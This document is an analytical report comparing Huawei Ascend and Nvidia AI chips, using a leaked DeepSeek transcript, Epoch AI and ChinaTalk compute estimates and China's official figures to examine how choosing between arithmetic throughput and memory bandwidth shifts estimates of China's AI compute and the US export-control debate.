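In a leaked transcript of a private investor meeting in May 2026, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says that about four Huawei chips equal one Nvidia GB300. *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), published by the Chinese business and technology site 虎嗅网, reproduces the transcript, which spread on WeChat. The editors warn that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it, that speech-recognition software had produced it, and that numbers could be wrong.

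The transcript of Liang Wenfeng's comments is probably genuine, though some of its figures could still be wrong. 李 and 温 (2026) report in a Chinese business daily (*梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*) that an institution that had invested in DeepSeek vouched for the contents. DeepSeek hadn't answered their questions. Feng (2026) also covered the comments for the South China Morning Post in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*.

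Liang compared DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips with about 4,000 Nvidia B-series chips. *DeepSeek* (2026), an article on a Serbian news site, reports that he also said training a model as large as the world's biggest would take about 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s. Both comparisons work out at four to one, which makes a transcription error less likely. Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* generalizes this to say that four Huawei accelerators match the performance of one Nvidia chip, but Liang's comparisons are better read as planning figures than as test results.

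Based on their 8-bit ratings, one GB300 is equivalent to 2.5 H100s. If four Ascend 950s match one GB300, each Ascend is equivalent to about 0.62 of an H100, while Epoch AI gets roughly half an H100 from the ratings. For both to be right, the Ascend would have to reach about 1.2 times the GB300's utilization. That is possible in inference, where the 950DT's memory helps it, but it would be surprising in training.

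Tech Buzz China and Cunningham tested the remark by modeling both chips. The table shows how many 950DTs equal one GB300.

| Basis | 950DTs per GB300 | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | about 2 | Ratings |
| Inference throughput | 2.9–3.3 | Model |
| Peak arithmetic | about 5 | Ratings |
| Training throughput | 8–10 | Model |

They conclude that four to one is reasonable for inference but far too generous for training large models. By their estimate, the 200,000 Ascends in Liang's training example would match only 20,000 to 25,000 GB300s, about half the number he reportedly gave. On paper, five Ascends equal one GB300, but this estimate puts the ratio at 8 to 10 in practice, so they expect the share of peak performance an Ascend achieves to be only 0.5 to 0.6 times that of a GB300.

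Tech Buzz China and Cunningham use a measured Nvidia speed in one of their checks on inference. In SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark, a rack of 72 GB300s could process about 79 billion tokens per day, or 1.1 billion per chip. They estimate that 16,000 Ascends could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens per day, or 190 to 300 million each. That makes a GB300 worth 3.7 to 5.7 Ascends. The Nvidia test used shorter prompts and better-tuned software, so the true ratio may be lower.

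The conversion ratio also depends on the 950 variant. The summary that 虎嗅网 published with the transcript mentions 16,000 "950" cards without specifying the variant. Huawei planned to start mass production of the 950PR in April 2026, and Tech Buzz China and Cunningham expected the 950DT late in the year, so many of DeepSeek's chips may have been 950PRs. A 950PR has a fifth of a GB300's memory bandwidth, so a four-to-one ratio would overstate its performance on decode as well.

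### How quickly measured factors change

A measured factor depends on each chip's software as well as its hardware, and the software can change much faster. Shan and colleagues tracked DeepSeek V4 on several chips for six weeks after its release. With one serving program, Nvidia's B300 became three times as fast in less than a week. The B200's throughput rose from about 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt on the same hardware, a factor of about 1.7.

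Suppose an Ascend had been half as fast as a B200 on the day of V4's release. Over those six weeks, the Ascend's conversion factor would have fallen to 0.3 if Huawei's software had stayed the same, or risen to about 0.6 if Huawei had doubled the chip's speed. In the second case, dividing Huawei's later result by Nvidia's first one would have given 1.0.

AMD's MI355X improved the most, becoming more than 100 times as fast in under a month. It started at a nearly useless one or two tokens per second per user because much of the model was running on slow substitute code. Part of the gain came from switching the experts' weights from FP8 to FP4. A test on the first day would have measured almost entirely how unfinished AMD's software was, rather than what the chip could do. Huawei had V4 working well from the start, so a similar jump is unlikely there, but an Ascend could look just as bad running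 a new model that Huawei hasn't prepared for.

More independent tests would help separate these effects. By June 2026, SemiAnalysis had repeatedly measured Nvidia and AMD chips with public test programs, while most published speeds for Ascends came from Huawei and its partners. Huawei has good reason to choose models and settings that suit its chips, and its engineers can spend months tuning them. The CloudMatrix results are detailed enough for an outsider with the same hardware to check, but a fair comparison would have to retest both the 910C and the H100, because a new H100 result would benefit from over a year of software improvements that the 910C's June 2025 speed doesn't reflect.

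## What the choice of measure does to estimates of Huawei's output and China's total

Epoch AI counts 800,000 Ascends for 2025, which equal 260,000 to 670,000 H100s depending on the measure. The 1.5 million it expects for 2026 equal 680,000 to 1.4 million H100s.

### Six conversions of the same chips

The table multiplies Epoch's unit counts for each year by the factors in each row, which come from the earlier sections, and rounds the totals to the nearest 10,000. The totals themselves are not published estimates. The 2025 fleet is 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs. The 2026 fleet is 430,000 910Cs, 750,000 950PRs and 320,000 950DTs. The ratings behind the factors are 320 trillion FP16 operations per second for the 910B, 752 trillion for the 910C, and Huawei's announced figures for the 950 series.

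| Measure | 910B | 910C | 950PR | 950DT | 2025 fleet, H100e | 2026 fleet, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed in formats of equal length, or TPP | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 520,000 | 870,000 |
| 910B and 910C in 16 bits, other chips in FP8 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 260,000 | 700,000 |
| Peak speed, adjusted to the reported 60 percent | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 410,000 | 680,000 |
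| Peak speed, adjusted to Huawei's CloudMatrix tests | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 620,000 | 1,030,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 1.19 | 670,000 | 1,150,000 |
| 950 series in FP4, H100 in FP8 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 520,000 | 1,410,000 |

The first row is slightly below Epoch's totals of 530,000 and 880,000 because Epoch gives the 910C a higher rating. The two adjusted rows are the least certain. They are based on the assumption that every other Ascend chip falls short of or exceeds its rating by the same proportion as the 910C did in one set of tests, which nobody has shown for the 950 series.

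The 910B's bandwidth is also less certain than the 910C's, because Huawei has never published the chip's specifications. But 1.6 terabytes per second is exactly half the 910C's figure, which makes sense for a chip with half as many compute dies and memory stacks. A 25 percent error in the 910B's bandwidth would change the 2025 total by only 24,000.

The choice of measure changes Huawei's growth rate as well as its level. Output rises by two-thirds from 2025 to 2026 if chips are compared by peak speed. It rises 2.7-fold if they are compared with the H100 running in FP8, because the 950 series supports FP8 and the older chips it replaces have to work in 16 bits. Defensible measures can therefore support either the claim that Huawei is catching up quickly or the claim that it is catching up slowly.

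Huawei's output as a percentage of Nvidia's changes less. By peak speed, Huawei's 2026 fleet is 3.8 percent of the 23 million H100e that Epoch expects from Nvidia. Epoch's bandwidth estimates imply that Nvidia will ship the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by bandwidth, which would put Huawei at 5 to 6 percent.

No single conversion factor per chip captures how Huawei intends the 950s to work together. Suppose H100s running a workload would spend half their time on prefill and half on decode. If every 950 did both jobs, the 2026 batch would replace about 595,000 H100s. If the 950PRs did only prefill and the 950DTs only decode, the same chips would replace about 760,000. The two groups are nearly balanced, since the 950PRs could replace 379,000 H100s doing only prefill and the 950DTs could replace 382,000 doing only decode. A shortage of 950DTs would therefore make the 950PRs less useful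 too, although the 950PRs' conversion factor would stay the same.

### Which matters more, the count or the measure?

Estimates of how many Ascends Huawei made in 2025 range from 200,000 to about 812,000, a factor of four. The choice of measure makes less difference, a factor of about 2.6 for the 2025 fleet and 2.1 for the 2026 fleet. However, nearly all of the disagreement about the count comes from one source, as the next table shows. The table converts four counts in three ways and assumes, generously, that all of the US Commerce Department's 200,000 chips were 910Cs.

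| Count for 2025 | By peak speed | 16 bits against FP8 | By bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 150,000 | 80,000 | 190,000 |
| Bernstein | 380,000 | 190,000 | 500,000 |
| Epoch AI | 520,000 | 260,000 | 670,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 550,000 | 270,000 | 700,000 |

Without the Commerce figure, the highest count gives only about 1.4 times as many H100e as the lowest, so the choice of measure matters more than the choice of count. There are good reasons to exclude that figure, since it fits badly with Huawei's revenue and may leave out chips with foreign parts. For an analyst who accepts it, the count matters most, but the mix of Ascend models also matters, because 200,000 Ascends would equal only 65,000 H100e if they were all 910Bs.

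Uncertainty about the chip count and the choice of measure also need different treatment. Huawei made a definite number of chips in 2025, and a teardown or a set of accounts could narrow the range of estimates. More evidence won't settle whether bandwidth or arithmetic is the right measure, because they describe different aspects of performance. Averaging the columns would produce a number that describes no workload. It makes more sense to give a range for the count within each measure and say which measure fits the use.

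### ChinaTalk's total for China

In ChinaTalk's 2026 estimate, China has access to 2.8 million H100e, about a quarter of which comes from Ascends. The estimate adds up four sources of computing power, all converted by peak 8-bit speed.

| Source | H100e | 90 percent range | Largest component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.5 million H20s |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | H100s, H200s and B200s |
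| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 1.25 million Ascends |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Data centres in Southeast Asia |
| Total | 2,845,000 | 1.8–4.8 million | |

Huawei's chips account for 701,000 H100-equivalents of the domestic total. Nine other Chinese companies share the remaining 204,000, led by Alibaba's chip business T-Head with 70,500. T-Head had sold about 470,000 chips, more than a third as many as Huawei, but ChinaTalk counts each one as 0.15 of an H100.

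Remote access is the largest source and the least certain. ChinaTalk simulated how large the overseas clusters that Chinese companies have built or rented might be, including one that ByteDance uses with the American company Oracle in the Malaysian state of Johor. It then added a multiplier for clusters nobody has found. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use this capacity for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data abroad. A reader objected that distance shouldn't matter much for training, and that Chinese rules on exporting user data are probably the bigger obstacle. The reader's argument is stronger because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other.

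ChinaTalk's overall range of 1.8 to 4.8 million runs almost exactly from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. That would be right if all four estimates were too low or too high together. If their errors are unrelated, some will cancel out, and a 90 percent range would be closer to 2.2 to 4 million.

Estimates of smuggling show how much the conversion can matter. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled through 2025, 47 percent more than ChinaTalk's figure, but its estimate of the number of chips is only 23 percent higher. Epoch assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s and B300s, so the average chip that year counts as 1.7 H100s, compared with 1.4 in ChinaTalk's estimate.

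For 2024, ChinaTalk used a median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and counted each chip as one H100. Epoch's version of the same estimate comes to 103,000 H100e, because about a third of the chips would have been older A100s.

A single news story can also change these estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's simulation gave 240,000 H100e for 2025 until news broke of an alleged scheme by Supermicro executives to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. ChinaTalk then raised the figure to 312,000.

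### The demand-side check

A second ChinaTalk article, by Nick Corvino, starts from the work that China's AI systems do and asks how many chips that would take. Corvino and the author of the first article compared results only after both had finished, and both had arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. Corvino's calculation has four steps:

1. Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses need about 237,000 H100e running continuously.
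2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55 percent of the time, so the work requires 431,000 H100e.
3. Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. If each chip trains for four months a year at 80 percent utilization, that requires another 128,000 H100e.
4. About 20 percent of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, so the combined 558,000 H100e implies a total of 2.8 million.

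The last step divides the result by 20 percent, a figure that comes from conversations and others' proposals, and so multiplies it by five. The total would be 1.9 million with 30 percent and 5.6 million with 10 percent. Because the total depends so heavily on this percentage, the estimate could have agreed with almost any plausible count of chips, and Corvino warns that both articles may be wrong in ways that cancel out.

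The calculation also seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 H100e already allows for inference chips being idle 45 percent of the time, for lack of requests, and training chips being idle eight months a year. But Corvino defines the 20 percent as the share of all chips doing anything at a given moment, and lists training hardware idle between runs among the reasons it is so low. By that definition, only the compute actually running should be divided by 20 percent. Inference uses 237,000 H100e and training a yearly average of 34,000. Dividing their sum by 20 percent gives about 1.4 million H100e, half the published figure.

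Even without this problem, the two articles use different units under the same name. The first measures an H100e in peak operations per second. The second works partly from tokens, at about 0.8 million per H100e-hour, so its H100e is any hardware that generates tokens as fast as an H100. An H20 counts as 0.15 H100e in the first article but could easily count as several times that in the second. Agreement between the two totals would mean more if China's chips all had about the same ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth as an H100.

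### Recounting the H20s

The choice of measure affects China's total most through the H20. Counting ChinaTalk's 1.5 million H20s by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed raises their total from 224,000 H100e to about 1.8 million. That increase is larger than any of the four sources in ChinaTalk's table.

Reconverting the Ascends changes ChinaTalk's total less than a quarter as much as reconverting the H20s by bandwidth does. ChinaTalk's 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs rise from 701,000 H100e to about 907,000 by bandwidth, or fall to about 350,000 if they run in 16-bit precision and the H100 runs in FP8. Converting both the H20s and the Ascends by bandwidth, and leaving every other chip as it is, raises the total from 2.8 million to 4.6 million H100e.

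But the H20s are equivalent to 1.8 million H100s only if they do nothing except decode for a few users at a time. If they also handle prefill, and an H100 would spend a fifth of its time on that stage, they are equivalent to about 750,000. If an H100 would spend half its time on prefill, the figure is about 400,000. For work limited by arithmetic, which includes most training, the original 224,000 is about right. Even the 400,000 figure raises China's total by 175,000 H100e, about as much as Epoch's estimate of Huawei's output in 2024.

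Which company's chips provide most of China's computing power also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source, but warns that rated speed may not reflect real performance. ChinaTalk's figures also put Huawei ahead, with 701,000 H100e against about 441,000 from legally imported Nvidia chips. By bandwidth, the H20s alone provide almost twice as much as all the Ascends. Counting smuggled Nvidia chips would widen Nvidia's lead in bandwidth and could put it back ahead in arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Epoch's Chinese total excludes them.

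### China's share of the world

ChinaTalk compares its estimate of 2.8 million H100e for China with about 20 million worldwide and concludes that China has access to more than an eighth of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's share is lower. It uses customs records and estimates of domestic production, and finds that since 2022 about 10 percent of AI compute has ended up in China, including the chips China makes itself, and 72 percent in the United States.

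Most of the difference comes from which compute is counted as China's. Customs records assign chips to the country where they arrive, so a cluster that ByteDance rents in Malaysia counts towards Malaysia. Excluding remote access, ChinaTalk's total for China is 1.8 million H100e, or 9 percent of its world total. Epoch's smuggling estimate implies a similar total of about 2 million, since it describes 660,000 H100e as roughly a third of China's compute. These estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk uses Epoch's data for many of its chip counts.

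All these shares are based on peak arithmetic performance. Counting the H20s and Ascends by bandwidth instead raises the share of compute located in China from 9 percent to about 16 percent, assuming the total for the rest of the world's chips is roughly the same on both measures.

Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the think tank's smuggling estimate, used a different unit to forecast how much compute China would acquire in 2026. His estimate was about 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 150,000 to 600,000. Legally imported H200s would provide about 60 percent of the total, domestically made Ascends about 25 percent, and smuggled chips and Ascends illegally made abroad the rest. He left out rented chips because China doesn't own them.

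Using a newer chip as the reference can obscure how many chips an estimate covers. His figure for H200s, about 192,000 B300-equivalents, means about 437,000 H200s if one B300 equals 2.27 of them, as it does by 8-bit speed. It means about 655,000 if the B300 also gets credit for FP4, as it does under TPP. Whichever count is right, most of these chips have probably not arrived, because Nvidia's chief executive has since put the company's share of the Chinese market at zero.

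Grunewald's forecast for Ascends comes to about 80,000 B300-equivalents. Epoch's 2026 fleet converts to about 380,000 by 8-bit speed and 254,000 by TPP with FP4, so the two forecasts are far apart whichever measure Grunewald used. They differ mainly on how many chips Huawei can finish. Grunewald expected an HBM shortage to limit production, while half of Epoch's chips are 950PRs, which don't need HBM. The 950PRs explain only part of the gap, because Epoch's fleet without them is still worth about 215,000 B300-equivalents by 8-bit speed.

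### The official total

China had 1,590 EFLOPS (1,590 quintillion operations per second) of "intelligent computing capacity" at the end of 2025, according to its government, which uses the term for computing power suited to AI. Zhang Yunming, a vice minister of industry and information technology, announced the figure in January 2026, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026). China's National Data Administration repeated it in June in its annual report on digital development, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The two agencies probably used the same count, so the second announcement adds little confirmation.

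The version of the official figure that a ChinaTalk reader cited omitted the number format, but the Chinese news site Huanqiu gives it as FP16 in its coverage of the June report. The official total is therefore about 1.6 million H100e if the government added up dense ratings, or 800,000 if it used sparse ones. Huanqiu doesn't specify which ratings the government used.

The dense reading fits the other evidence better. It puts the official figure at 1.6 million H100e, which lies between ChinaTalk's total of 1.37 million for legal imports and domestic chips and its total of 1.82 million with smuggled chips included. The sparse reading would mean that the government missed about 40 percent of even the legal imports and domestic chips. That is possible, because some chips are always waiting for a data centre, but it would be a large omission.

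The growth of the official total is harder to explain. It stood at 788 EFLOPS at the end of June 2025, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025), so it doubled in six months. The increase equals about 811,000 H100e, close to the 842,000 H100e obtained by adding Epoch's estimate of Huawei's output for all of 2025 to ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling for the same year. China is very unlikely to have received that many chips in half a year while official Nvidia exports were on hold. Some of the increase probably came from chips delivered earlier, and some may have come from data centres the government had not counted before.

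China's total had risen to 2,185 EFLOPS by the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). That equals about 2.2 million H100e by dense FP16. A Chinese-language report from Xinhua (2026) confirms that the figure is in FP16 and puts the increase over a year at 177 percent. This increase is consistent with the earlier figure of 788 EFLOPS, so the government appears to have used the same format throughout. The ministry is aiming for 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). That would be 9.9 million H100e in dense FP16, less than half of what Epoch expects Nvidia to ship in 2026 alone.

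Older official figures can't be compared with this series without conversion. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) cites a national target of 300 EFLOPS for 2025, but that target is in FP32, a 32-bit format in which chips are much slower. The target also covered all of China's computing capacity, so the 1,590 EFLOPS of AI capacity doesn't mean that China beat it fivefold.

The government can directly observe only part of the computing power it counts. A state monitoring platform could track 857,000 PFLOPS in December 2025 and assign work to 96,000, according to *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (Gao, 2025). If those figures use the same format as the total, the platform tracked 54 percent of China's AI computing power and could assign work to 6 percent.

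The industry ministry also reports that China's computing facilities had an overall utilization rate of 71.4 percent in June 2026. This doesn't necessarily contradict Corvino's 20 percent, because the two figures may measure different things. The ministry's rate covers all computing facilities, including those unrelated to AI, and it could describe how full the racks are, even if the equipment in them is idle. Epoch, for example, uses a rack occupancy rate of about 76 percent for one part of Inner Mongolia.

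### Horinger

That 76 percent comes from the area around Horinger, Huawei's data centre campus near Hohhot. The campus offers a physical check on some of these numbers. Epoch AI uses satellite images to work out when each building starts running, looking for signs such as water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured streaks on the fans, which show that they are spinning. It then estimates the electrical power available for computing from the cooling equipment, and converts that into computing capacity using the efficiency of the chips it believes are inside.

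By this method, the first building was running in June 2025 with 19,000 H100e. A second was running by May 2026 and a third by August, which brought the site to 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts. Epoch expects a fourth by the end of 2026, which would bring the site to 104,000 H100e.

The images can't show which chips are in the racks at Horinger. Epoch believes the site uses both 910Bs and 910Cs, and 81,000 H100e could be about 102,000 910Cs or 250,000 910Bs. Epoch has to assume a conversion factor to get from megawatts to H100e, so its estimate for the site can't be used to check whether 0.76 is the right factor for a 910C.

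The site is more useful for testing the unit counts. Horinger alone could hold the roughly 100,000 910Cs that Huawei reportedly reserved for itself in 2025. This fits the higher production estimates somewhat better than the Commerce Department's 200,000, although one campus can't rule out the lower figure. A stronger test would be to look for the rest of Huawei's chips. Epoch's estimates of Huawei's output for 2024 and 2025 add up to 710,000 H100e, which at Horinger's efficiency would need about 1,500 megawatts, or almost nine sites of Horinger's size. However, many of the chips will be in smaller data centres that are harder to spot from above.

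Data centres can also be compared by power, which requires no conversion factor. The largest AI data centre in the world is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts at 1.1 million H100e and 946 megawatts. Horinger has 18 percent of Colossus 2's power but 7 percent of its peak arithmetic, because Nvidia's B200s and B300s perform about 2.5 times as many operations per second for each megawatt as Huawei's chips do. Horinger has 8 to 10 percent of Colossus 2's memory bandwidth, depending on Horinger's mix of 910Bs and 910Cs.

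The choice of measure also affects how efficient the building planned for 2028 seems compared with the existing ones. Its 950DTs would add 37,000 H100e and need 135 megawatts, which is 274 H100e per megawatt. The site today provides 476, so the new building would seem much less efficient. Measured by bandwidth, it would provide the equivalent of about 670 H100s per megawatt, within the existing buildings' range of 570 to 710.

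## What the conversions show about export controls

Both sides of the American debate over selling AI chips to China cite Huawei's hardware. Supporters of export controls add up the computing power of all the chips Huawei makes and get a few percent of Nvidia's total. Supporters of sales compare single systems, or shares of the Chinese market, and conclude that Huawei is already a serious rival. Huawei could supply most of China's new chips and still produce less than 5% as much computing power as Nvidia.

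### The case for keeping controls

McGuire's main example is a sale of three million H200s to China in 2026. McGuire estimates that these chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in any single year before 2028 or 2029.

An H200 counts as one H100e by TPP, so the sale would equal 3 million H100e. In McGuire's aggressive production case, Huawei produces about 1.3 million H100e in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, so its annual production could match the sale in 2028 at the earliest. The sale would be 3.4 times as large as the 880,000 H100e that Epoch expects from Huawei in 2026.

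Huawei's faster schedule makes the date less certain. If half of the 4 million chips in McGuire's aggressive case for 2027 were Ascend 960s, Huawei would make about 3 million H100e that year and match the sale a year earlier than he said. But 4 million chips is well over twice Epoch's forecast for 2026, and Huawei would need enough memory for all of them.

Epoch AI supports the claim that Huawei can't easily overcome its limits. It estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM in 2028 as its Chinese suppliers could provide, Huawei's output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

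### The case for selling chips

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that controls gave Huawei the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that Nvidia's share there had gone from 95 percent to zero. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He also thought it would hurt the United States if DeepSeek's models ran on Huawei chips, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Huang warns DeepSeek running on Huawei chips would be ‘horrible’*.

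David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, made a similar case for lifting the ban on the H20. Wccftech quotes him as saying Huawei could use its market share in China to "scale up to compete with the U.S. globally". China then told its companies to stop buying H20s. According to Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*, some White House officials saw this as a win for Huawei and began looking for a chip that China would accept.

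Officials saw selling the H200 as a compromise between a total ban, which they feared would help Huawei, and sales of the newer Blackwell chips, according to The Express Tribune (2025). Sacks said the United States could take market share from Huawei by selling "not the best but lagging chips", Asianet Newsable reports. The lag was supposed to be about 18 months. A B300 is rated at 2.3 times the H200's 8-bit throughput and 1.7 times its memory bandwidth.

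The two claims in this position are in some tension. If Huawei's systems are already as good as Nvidia's, H200s add little to China's capabilities, but Chinese companies also have less reason to buy them instead of Huawei's. The claims fit together best if Huawei's chips are competitive in quality but in short supply. In that case, though, H200s would add to China's total compute before they took any sales from Huawei.

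### CloudMatrix and the H200 decision

President Trump announced the H200 sales on 8 December 2025. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) reports, citing one person familiar with the discussions, that he had judged the security risk to be lower because Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance. Officials had considered everything from a complete ban to unlimited exports that would overwhelm Huawei.

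Bloomberg's reporting, which the House Select Committee on China quotes, says officials found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72. This is fair for a single system, since CloudMatrix is about 1.7 times as fast on paper, but not for the individual chips. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* describes both CloudMatrix and its 910C chips as on par with the H200 and the NVL72, but a 910C has about three-quarters of an H200's arithmetic throughput and two-thirds of its memory bandwidth.

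Whether H200s would add much to China's supply depends on how many systems Huawei can build. The officials reportedly also relied on estimates that it could make a few million 910Cs in 2026. Two million would equal about 1.5 million H100e, which would make a modest sale of H200s look less important. Epoch expects 430,000, or about 330,000 H100e. The system comparison was roughly right, so the officials' biggest mistake was probably the chip count.

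John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, raised a similar objection in a letter to the Commerce Secretary four days after the announcement. He called total compute the decisive factor and pointed out that CloudMatrix needs more than five times as many chips. He asked for a briefing on the evidence by 15 January 2026. The new sales rule took effect that same day.

McGuire's comparison of systems errs in the other direction, by exaggerating Nvidia's lead. He calculates that by 2027 Huawei could have made fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 Atlas 950 SuperPoDs, while Nvidia would have made almost 300,000 "comparable" racks. Huawei's total is less than 2 percent of Nvidia's by number. But on paper a CloudMatrix equals about 1.7 GB200 racks and an Atlas 950 equals about 21, so Huawei's systems would be worth about 21,000 GB200 racks, or 7 percent of Nvidia's number. McGuire's figures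 for Huawei's share by TPP are lower, at 2 to 5 percent a year, because Nvidia's later racks are much faster than the GB200 version.

### Which conclusions depend on the measure

The table compares the main claims by arithmetic throughput and by memory bandwidth. The 2025 shares use Epoch's count of Ascends and McGuire's mix of Nvidia chips, and exclude any added throughput from FP4.

| Comparison | By 8-bit throughput | By memory bandwidth |
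|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's, 2025 | about 6% | about 7% |
| Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's, 2026 | about 4% | 5–6% |
| Three million H200s relative to Huawei's 2026 output | 3.4 times | 3.7 times |
| One CloudMatrix 384 relative to one GB200 NVL72 | 1.7 times | 2.1 times |
| One 950DT relative to one H200 | 0.5 times | 0.8 times |
| One 910C relative to one H20 | 5 times | 0.8 times |

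Huawei's share is small on both measures. Epoch estimates it at below 4 percent for 2026, and at most 6 percent at the extremes of its confidence intervals. Converting that upper limit by bandwidth raises it to about 9 percent. Adjusting for measured performance, even with the favourable CloudMatrix tests, would raise the central estimate only to about 4.5 percent.

The claim that Huawei is falling further behind is less certain. Huawei's share drops by about a third from 2025 to 2026 when measured by throughput, but only slightly when measured by bandwidth, and a modest error in the chip counts could account for that slight drop.

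Huawei's technical lag behind Nvidia also depends on the measure used. Epoch puts it at about four years because the 950DT has half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which began shipping in 2022. The 950DT's bandwidth is between that of the H100 and that of the H200, which followed in 2024, so the lag in bandwidth is two to four years. McGuire's claim that the 950s are weaker than the H200 is correct on both measures.

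Whether the 910C or the H20 ranks higher depends on the measure. A 910C is worth five H20s by throughput, which makes the H20 look like a poor substitute and little threat to Huawei. But the H20 has 25 percent more bandwidth, and in 2025 it could generate tokens for a few users faster than any chip Huawei sold. On that measure, it seems both to compete with Huawei and to give China a capability it couldn't get at home.

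The H20's advantage is narrow if each chip has to do both stages of inference. Under the formula for combining prefill and decode, the H20 beats the 910C only on workloads where an H100 would spend less than about 4 percent of its time on prefill. Above that share, the H20 loses more time to its slow arithmetic than it saves through its bandwidth. A company that uses separate chips for the two stages can avoid the problem by using H20s only for decode.

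Huawei's 950DT has since matched the H20's bandwidth and has more than three times its arithmetic throughput. A Chinese company that could get either chip would have little reason to choose an H20. But Epoch expects only 320,000 950DTs in 2026, so H20s could still add a lot of decode capacity.

Whether Nvidia's sales displace Huawei's also depends on whether Huawei has chips left to sell. Huawei admitted in September 2026 that it couldn't keep up with demand. While that lasts, a Chinese company that buys an H20 or H200 mostly adds to the country's supply, because another customer will take the Ascend it would have bought. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues against Huang in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that there is no real competition in chip sales while everyone is short of computing power.

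Sacks's argument could still hold over a longer period if lost sales left Huawei with less money to expand. But the Chinese government can replace some of that money. Bloomberg reported that the government was considering up to $70 billion in incentives for chipmakers (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). Epoch also expects memory to limit Huawei's output for the next few years, and more revenue won't quickly fix that shortage. Competition from Nvidia would probably hurt Huawei more once Chinese factories could make plenty of HBM.

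### Writing limits into the rules

The 2023 export thresholds did not limit memory bandwidth, which allowed exports of the H20. The 2026 rules limit bandwidth in some cases but not others.

| Rule | Limit on TPP | Limit on memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Export thresholds, 2023 | 4,800, or less for dense chips | none |
| Case-by-case licences for China, January 2026 | under 21,000 | under 6,500 GB/s |
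| 25 percent tariff, 2026 | 14,000–17,500, or 20,800–21,100 | 4,500–5,000 GB/s, or 5,800–6,200 GB/s |
| Remote access, November 2026 | 12,000,000 per data centre | none |

The H200, with a TPP of 15,832 and 4,800 GB/s of bandwidth, falls within both limits for case-by-case review, while the B300 exceeds both. According to the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile, the bandwidth limit covers every kind of memory, including cheaper types mounted outside the chip's package, so a designer can't get around it by replacing HBM.

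The B30A, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia proposed for China, shows why the rule needs both limits. McGuire says the H200 has 20 percent more bandwidth than the B30A, which implies that the B30A has about 4,000 GB/s, half as much as the B300. That is within the bandwidth limit. If its arithmetic performance is also half the B300's, its TPP is 27,000 with FP4 and 18,000 without, so it exceeds the TPP limit only because the government counts FP4. The rule excludes it anyway, because a chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

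The tariff's limits are even more specific, because a chip must fall within set ranges for both TPP and bandwidth. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* lists these ranges in pairs. The H200 falls within the first pair. The H100 has the same TPP but falls outside because it has much less bandwidth. A rule based only on TPP would treat the two chips the same.

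The Bureau of Industry and Security also set several conditions that have nothing to do with a chip's speed:

- Exports to China must not delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity needed for them.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves the United States.
- The buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter must give the government a list of remote users from China and certain other countries.
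- Military users may not buy the chips or use them remotely.

A company's total exports of a chip to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The regulation states this cap in TPP, but the cap applies to each product separately, so it works like a limit on the number of chips.

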